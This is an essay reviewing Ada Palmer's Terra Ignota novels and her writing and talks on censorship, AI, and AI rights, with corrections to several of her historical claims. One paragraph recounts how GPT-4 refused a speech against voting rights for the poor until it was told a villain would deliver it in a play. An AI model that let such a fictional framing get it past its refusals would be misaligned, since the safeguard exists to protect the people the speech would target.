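A novelist controls events even more completely than a game designer, and Palmer uses that control in Terra Ignota to imagine people steering a whole civilisation. The series consists of *Too Like the Lightning* (2016), *Seven Surrenders* and *The Will to Battle* (both 2017), and *Perhaps the Stars* (2021). She wrote the first three more slowly than the publication dates suggest. She told Matey that she finished the first novel in 2008 and then spent years finding a publisher.

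The story opens in 2454, after about three centuries of peace. Flying cars can take people anywhere on earth within two hours, so they can commute from any place to any other. Most adults belong to a Hive, a nation without territory, which they choose when they come of age. After the devastating Church Wars, the law forbids public discussion of religion, and people talk about their beliefs in private with a guide called a sensayer. Palmer also draws on her research on censorship. The first book opens with a page of permissions from the censors, warning that it discusses the religious beliefs of living people.

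Palmer built this world by asking which institutions are now in flux. The Hives came from a conversation she overheard at a research institute in Florence. A Spanish husband and an Australian wife, living in Italy with one child born in Britain and another in the United States, were discussing which of five citizenships would be best for the children. She imagined a world in which countries had to compete for citizens. For religion, she started from polls taken between 2000 and 2006. As she remembers them, about ten per cent of Americans switched their answer from "Christian" to "other". Many still believed but disliked what the churches were doing. She asked what someone with a private religion would need, and modelled the sensayer on a therapist. Because so much fresh produce goes to waste on its way to the kitchen, her characters own trees they can program to grow whatever fruit they choose.

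Palmer also decided in 2006 that in the future her novels depict, the United States would have destroyed itself during the twenty-first century, leaving the European Union as the model for democratic government. Matey found this implausible when he first read it, but much less so by 2026. Palmer says she chose such developments because they could happen, not because she thought they would, so the novels are hard to score as forecasts. One guess that has come to look more plausible also doesn't show that the method works.

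### A peace that breaks into war

The narrator, Mycroft Canner, is a notorious criminal sentenced to a life of service. He writes in the style of the eighteenth century, argues with an imaginary reader, conceals important facts and sometimes hallucinates. He also adores the powerful people he works for, so his version of events resembles the Great Man history that Palmer criticises. Readers have to decide how much of the story these people really control.

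They control more than anyone suspected. The long peace has depended partly on a secret group that for generations has murdered carefully chosen people to stop crises from growing. The group has steered history, but when its secret comes out, the Hives stop trusting one another and the world moves towards war. Some characters are willing to destroy a good world to protect or create a better one. Palmer told Matey that the series rejects this idea and faults those who accepted war too quickly.

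Once the war has begun, her characters face the same problem as her students, who can't prevent the flood but can still dig channels. For example, everyone is safer if soldiers wear uniforms, because armies can then tell fighters from civilians, but each side could gain an advantage by hiding its own soldiers. One leader suggests that people might simply choose to wear them, and most do. Palmer calls this kind of result a partial victory, and thinks all real victories are partial. Those who fail to keep the peace can still try for the smallest and least destructive war.

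### Set-sets and rights for future AIs

Two of Palmer's inventions relate to artificial intelligence, although she completed the first novel long before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. One is the set-sets, people raised from early childhood to process data. In *The Long History of AI*, a 2026 podcast episode from Fix The News, Palmer explained that they grow up inside something like virtual reality, which turns huge quantities of data into sights, sounds and touch all over the body. They don't see the sun or walk around with other people until they are much older, and they hate being out of their suits. In the novels, set-sets manage flying-car traffic, a job most readers would expect a computer to do.

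A movement called Nurturism wants to ban raising children as set-sets. Its supporters argue that a small child can't agree to such an upbringing and can never undo it. The adult set-sets reply that they like their lives and perceive things that nobody else can. Neither argument settles the matter by itself, since no child chooses its upbringing, and the training that made the set-sets useful also shaped what they enjoy.

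The second invention is a law that gives civil rights to sentient AIs before any exist. It comes from the Utopians, the Hive most devoted to technology and space, who are slowly making Mars habitable and have their capital on the Moon. When the Hives were forming their new political order, the Utopians would join only if the others promised these rights. Palmer uses the term "empathy sphere" for all the beings that a person counts as just as real and important as themselves, and the law extends that sphere to beings that do not yet exist.

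A good argument for making the promise early is that while no sentient AI exists, nobody loses money by agreeing to free one. But the promise is also easy to break later, because the law doesn't say how to recognise a sentient machine. A company that wanted to keep its AI as property could support the law and then deny that it applied.

The Utopians' law in Terra Ignota clearly follows Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy*. Palmer explained on the podcast that Tezuka had heard that Isaac Asimov wrote about "robot laws", but hadn't been able to read the stories. Asimov's laws are rules built into robots to stop them from harming people, but Tezuka used the phrase for a civil rights act that gives robots citizenship and the vote.

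### Awards and criticism

Palmer won the John W. Campbell Award for best new writer (now the Astounding Award) in 2017. *Too Like the Lightning* won the Compton Crook Award for best first novel the same year, and the Terra Ignota series won France's Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire for best foreign novel in 2023. The Polish editions of the first and last books also won prizes. None of the novels has won a Hugo, but *Too Like the Lightning* was a finalist for best novel in 2017 and Terra Ignota was a finalist for best series in 2022. People can easily mistake the Campbell for a Hugo because Palmer received it at the Hugo ceremony, as she describes on Ex Urbe.

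Critics have mostly admired the depth of the world and the seriousness of the ideas. Doctorow calls the books "scintillating and thought-provoking", though he is a colleague and so not a neutral judge. The most common objection is that they are hard to read. Palmer introduces a large cast, many of whom have several names and titles, and often shows an institution at work long before she explains it. Mycroft interrupts the story to discuss Voltaire or Diderot, and the first volume stops in the middle of the plot. Some of this difficulty serves a purpose, since a future as distant as the early 1600s ought to be confusing. But it also limits how many people will learn about historical change from the novels, which matters because Palmer thinks fiction teaches it better than scholarship does.

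The treatment of gender has divided readers more sharply. People in 2454 call everyone "they" and consider it rude to mention gender. Mycroft insists on using "he" and "she", depending on whether someone strikes him as masculine or feminine, regardless of their body or wishes. The James Tiptree Jr. Award, for fiction that explores gender, put *Too Like the Lightning* on its honours list. Other readers found it tiring or hurtful to read a narrator who misgenders people and relies on old stereotypes about women. Palmer's defenders answer that Mycroft is meant to be wrong, and that his society has stopped talking about gender without getting rid of it. This explains why she chose such a narrator, but readers who dislike his habit still encounter it through most of four long books.

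## From the printing press to AI

Palmer came to AI more through her research on censorship than through her novels. From 2018 to 2021 she, Adrian Johns and Cory Doctorow compared how people controlled information after the invention of printing with how they control it online. Her CV lists nine filmed discussions among experts, which the three organised with help from a Kickstarter campaign, and a library exhibition that thirty-five undergraduates contributed to.

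Palmer holds that most censorship is self-censorship, usually encouraged on purpose by someone in power. She told Fix The News that the Inquisition could never destroy every copy of a printed book, but it could frighten other authors out of writing another by making an example of Galileo. In a 2019 essay for the website Boing Boing, she compared the European Union's copyright directive to the Inquisition. The directive made large platforms responsible for what their users upload, and critics expected the platforms to check every upload in advance, as official licensers had once checked books.

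In December 2022 Palmer helped the security expert Bruce Schneier and four others organise the first International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy, an invitation-only meeting at Harvard. She spoke there about choosing officials by lot, which some reformers recommend as a way to keep money out of politics. Florence filled its offices by drawing names from bags, but the Medici still took over by controlling whose names went in.

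Palmer returned as a speaker in 2024. Schneier (2025), in *Third Interdisciplinary Workshop on Reimagining Democracy (IWORD 2024)*, summarises her warning that comparing a proposed political system with an existing one is like comparing a new fridge with a battered old one. She argued that every system deteriorates over time, so designers should work out beforehand how theirs will begin to fail.

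The 2025 meeting took place at Yale. According to IWORD's *International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy 2025* (2025), its theme was "Democracy and a Fair Economy in the Age of AI", and Google DeepMind was among the funders. Palmer's talk on 10 December took this theme as its title, with "A Historical View" added. The agenda lists her in the session on institutions, not the one on AI (IWORD, 2025). The organisers have posted summaries of the talks from 2022 to 2024 but none from 2025, so the best evidence of her views on AI is a 2023 essay and her 2026 interviews and podcasts.

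### Gutenberg's unsold Bibles

*We are an information revolution species* (Palmer, 2023) appeared in the AI Anthology, a collection edited by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Palmer begins the essay by claiming that people have been living in an information revolution for twenty generations. By this she means a long change in how people copy and spread information, with many stages.

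Her favourite example is Johannes Gutenberg, whose story she told in the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*. Gutenberg could produce 300 Bibles for the cost of one, but he worked in a small German town where, she says, only priests could legally read the Bible, so he sold seven and went bankrupt. The bank that seized his press also went bankrupt, as did his apprentices, who fled their debts to Venice. Travellers changed ships there, so a printer could give ten Bibles to each of thirty captains bound for thirty cities. Later, printers took a thousand copies of one book to a fair, traded with one another, and went home with five copies each of 200 books.

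Much of what Palmer says about Gutenberg himself is wrong. In March 1455 the humanist Aeneas Piccolomini, who became Pope Pius II in 1458, reported that all the Bibles had buyers before the printers had finished them. Gutenberg did lose his equipment that year to his creditor Johann Fust, but Fust went into business with Gutenberg's former assistant and prospered. Palmer's point about distribution fits other printers better. In 1472 Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, two Germans who had brought printing to Italy, complained to the pope that their house was full of unsold books.

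Palmer says printers weren't making money until the 1490s. Pamphlets followed in the 1510s and made the Reformation possible, and newspapers came later. She counts about 150 years of successive upheavals from one invention. To show how fast pamphlets travelled, she says London printers had published Luther's Ninety-Five Theses within seventeen days of their appearance in Wittenberg. This is doubtful, because the surviving editions from 1517 come from Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel, and in March 1518 Erasmus apparently still thought a copy worth sending to Thomas More in England.

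The general pattern holds despite these corrections. A machine's effects depend on who can sell, carry and use what it makes. Palmer points out that e-books existed by the 1970s but had no real market until Amazon's Kindle. AI fits the pattern less well, because its distribution network already existed. When OpenAI put ChatGPT on a website in November 2022, people around the world could use it the same day. Palmer concedes in the essay that the AI revolution will be faster, but she doesn't consider how much of the earlier adjustment depended on the slow pace of change.

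### Who gets to make things

Palmer also thinks each stage gives more people the power to create. Her students often say they want to write a screenplay about the Renaissance when they really want to see the film. She predicted in 2023 that within five years students in a Shakespeare class might use AI to direct three versions of a scene instead of writing a final essay. A child who invents a superhero could make the movie, and a victim of injustice could make a documentary about it without a studio's money.

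From this she draws a much broader conclusion, that wider expression "always aids the democratization of power". Her examples include the Reformation, the American Revolution, the civil rights movement and the Arab Spring. The Arab Spring is an awkward example because by 2023 Egypt had a new military-backed strongman, Syria and Yemen had been through years of civil war, and Tunisia's president had dismantled much of the only democracy the uprisings produced.

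Palmer now describes the effects more cautiously. When Matey suggested in 2026 that the printing press had also helped to spread witch-burning, Palmer agreed. "Accelerants are good and bad," she said. "They just accelerate it." She didn't mention the essay, but her remark is hard to reconcile with it, because a technology that speeds up persecution as readily as reform can't always help democracy. Her later view fits the history better and makes the outcome depend on how people use the technology.

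It also depends on who owns the technology. A sixteenth-century dissident could buy a press and hide it, but someone who makes a film with AI usually relies on a company's model. Unless they can run an open model themselves, the company sets the price and the rules. Palmer tested some of those rules for her essay by asking two OpenAI models for a speech in favour of taking the vote away from the poor. The older GPT-3.5 wrote one, but GPT-4 refused until she claimed that a villain would deliver the speech in a play supporting voting rights.

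She took the refusal as a sign of progress and hoped that later versions would offer speeches for the play's heroes too. She did not ask who decides what the model will refuse, which is odd for a historian of censorship, since a company that can train its model to defend voting rights can also train it to avoid criticising a government.

### The leaky cup

Palmer accepts that AI threatens people's jobs. Scribes, quill-makers and typists faced the same threat, she writes, and they needed safety nets and retraining. But she blames bad policy for the harm. Artists and actors were struggling before AI, she argues, because copyright mainly serves monopolies and most of the profit from a hit song goes to stockholders. She compares AI to a precious elixir poured into a leaky cup, and says we should fix the cup rather than fear the elixir. Repairs could include changing copyright practice and introducing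 a universal basic income.

The leaky cup explains why musicians are already poor, but it doesn't show how much poorer AI could make them. A singer who gets a small share of each sale gets nothing when a listener generates a song instead. Palmer also doesn't say how copyright should change. Stronger rights might let authors charge AI companies for training on their books, but many of those rights belong to large publishers and studios, the sort of monopolies she complains about.

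Palmer's case for retraining relies on the example of accountants. When spreadsheets did in seconds what had taken them weeks, they learned to use the new tool and did more. She expects lawyers to do the same, so that a poor client might need one hour of expensive legal time instead of ten. That would be very good for the client, but lawyers would need ten times as many clients to stay as busy as before, and AI would have to still be unable to do the remaining hour of work. Basic income is a more reliable remedy than retraining because it doesn't assume there will be new jobs to train for, though it needs a government willing to raise the money.

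### "Precedented times"

Palmer believes the past is a good guide to all of this. She told Matey that computers, the internet, mobile phones and social media are stages of a single technological revolution, though people keep telling her they have lived through ten in thirty years. She thinks we live in "precedented times", a phrase she considered as an essay title.

One of her precedents for AI fakery is false news. Shakespeare worried about it in 1600, and in 1835 the *New York Sun* reported that there were men on the moon. She argues in the essay that people always learn to see through new kinds of fakery, which is why old advertisements now seem clumsy. The advertisements are weak evidence, since they weren't aimed at us and people don't notice the fakes that still fool them. People may well learn to recognise AI fakes too, but the fakes could influence an election or a war first.

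A more serious objection is that AI can do some of the thinking, whereas print only carried thoughts. New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) criticises Tyler Cowen and others for comparing AI to the press, which spread ideas but couldn't produce them. It proposes a different precursor to AI, the written methods of calculation that came to Europe with Arabic numerals and gave everyone who followed the steps the same answer. A reader of Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that a scribe who lost his job to the press could still earn a living with his mind, but AI can analyse, summarise and write, so it competes with the skills a displaced professional would fall back on.

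Some other speakers at the 2024 workshop shared this concern. According to Schneier's summaries, Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, asked the audience to imagine what will happen if all intellectual labour is free. Ivan Vendrov, of the AI company Midjourney, compared AI to the arrival of nuclear weapons and thought people were vastly underestimating its effect on government.

Palmer doesn't seem to have answered the objection directly. She comes closest on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where she counts large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce language) as one more application of the computer. They are, but that doesn't settle whether they will affect people in the same way as earlier applications. Unlike the technologies in earlier stages of her revolution, AI systems were by late 2026 proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades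 and finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Her precedents are still useful for predicting how governments will try to control a new medium or how rumours will spread through it, but much less useful for predicting what will happen to experts. Printing created work for humanists because publishers needed people to correct ancient texts and write notes, whereas a publisher can now use an AI system for both.

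### Peers, pets and layers of consciousness

If AI can do intellectual work, people may also wonder whether they owe it anything. Palmer approaches this question through the empathy sphere, the beings a person counts as equals, and identifies its limits by reading old utopias. Thomas More's *Utopia* has slaves, and some utopias from the early twentieth century give women no rights, so modern readers don't find them utopian. Many readers would now also object to a perfect society that slaughtered whales, but few would object if it killed mushrooms.

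Palmer notices that people treat machines similarly. Throwing out an old robot vacuum cleaner feels a bit strange, as if it were a pet, but nobody thinks of it as a roommate. An enslaved robot with a human-like mind makes readers uncomfortable. Palmer is proud that science fiction has prepared people to give such beings rights before any exist, as the Utopians do in Terra Ignota. But the empathy sphere describes how people feel, and feelings can be wrong. People might sympathize with a friendly chatbot that has no experiences and feel nothing for a conscious machine that controls a factory.

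She would decide what belongs in the sphere by asking which layers of consciousness a being has, rather than simply whether it is conscious. She takes the idea partly from Michel de Montaigne, the sixteenth-century essayist, who described recovering from a blow to the head. Parts of him seemed to wake up before others, and he wondered which of them had been him. Palmer would similarly ask what lies beneath an AI system's answers, what happens when someone turns parts of it off, and how much it saves and passes on to itself. She would ask such questions about elephants and octopuses too.

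She also uses an older scheme of appetites, passions and reason, which she credits mainly to Aristotle, though it is closer to Plato's. Aristotle divided the soul's powers into nutrition, which even plants have; perception, which animals also have; and reason, which he thought only humans had. In both schemes the higher powers build on the lower ones. Large language models don't fit this pattern, because they can solve problems that require reasoning in people but have no hunger or body. Palmer's co-host, Angus Hervey, compared them to the angels of Christian theology, who have reason without appetites. Palmer's layers are a good list of things to investigate, but she doesn't say which of them would be enough to justify rights.

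She doubts that today's language models qualify. Hervey told her that the biologist Richard Dawkins had decided Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was conscious after talking to it for three days. Palmer replied that Descartes wouldn't have trusted such an impression and would have wanted to take the system apart. She suggested that a language model may be very good at writing persuasive sentences but fail any test of "knowing things long-term". She admitted that when she wrote Terra Ignota she underestimated how quickly people would announce that they had met an AI.

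Palmer thinks disappointment has made people too eager. Twentieth-century science fiction promised moon bases and alien friends by 2000, and neither came. A talking machine looks like the one promise that might still come true, so people don't want to test it carefully. This is a good reason to distrust one's excitement, but it isn't evidence about the machines. Her point about memory is also less decisive, because many chatbots now keep notes between conversations and people with severe amnesia are still conscious.

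### Two kinds of robot law

Palmer thinks the people who build AI grew up with two opposite traditions of robot stories. Laws restrain robots in Isaac Asimov's stories and free them in Osamu Tezuka's. She traces the English-language tradition to fears of uprisings by workers or slaves. She says that in postwar Japan newspapers couldn't discuss the atom bomb but the censors ignored children's comics, so Tezuka could use robots to teach children about racism and fascism. In *Astro Boy* a dictator called Hitlini tries to purge his country of robots, and the hero learns from Black activists in America how to organise a civil rights movement. From the 1980s onwards, manga reached large numbers of English-speaking readers, including many future engineers.

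The contrast is helpful but too simple. Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, and in *The Bicentennial Man* (1976) he wrote about a robot who asks the law to recognise him as human. Palmer also puts the start of *Astro Boy* in the mid-1940s. In *Heart of Japanese Animation Beats in a Robot Boy*, Brooke (2003) dates the character to 1951. The American occupation had closed its censorship office two years earlier, so Tezuka probably had less need to hide his subject than Palmer suggests.

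She makes a bigger mistake in a story about Astro Boy's birthday, which Tezuka set on 7 April 2003. Palmer says that Japan's government issued him a birth certificate that year because it wanted to be the first to recognise the civil rights of an AI. In fact, the city of Niiza, near Tokyo, registered him as a resident. Alexander (2003), in *Astro Boy A Japanese Citizen?*, reports that the form showed his picture, gave the address of Tezuka's production company and named Professor Ochanomizu, his guardian in the comics, as head of the household. Alexander doesn't mention AI rights. A blogger on City-Cost notes that the certificate was symbolic and had no legal force. The national parliament did host an exhibition for the birthday, according to Brooke, which may explain the confusion between the city and the national government.

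### Who pays for the harm

Palmer admires the tradition that Tezuka began and fears that companies will exploit it. She argues that if an AI system is a person with rights, the company that made it can say that the system, not the company, is responsible for any harm it does. She counts some supporters of AI rights among the best people she knows and others among the most disingenuous.

She compares them to the two sides in the Spanish crown's 1550 debate over the conquest of the Americas. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended the conquest by arguing that the native peoples were naturally inferior, and Bartolomé de las Casas defended their full humanity. Palmer says that Las Casas won, though the judges never announced a clear verdict and Spain kept its empire. In 1550 the powerful gained by denying that others were fully human. She warns that companies may now gain by insisting that their products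 are persons, but they could also profit from arguing the opposite, since they would not have to pay or free their property.

Palmer doesn't name a company that has tried to avoid liability in this way, and giving AI rights wouldn't be enough to let one do so. Employers are usually liable for harm their employees cause in the course of their work, even though employees have full civil rights. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to AI.
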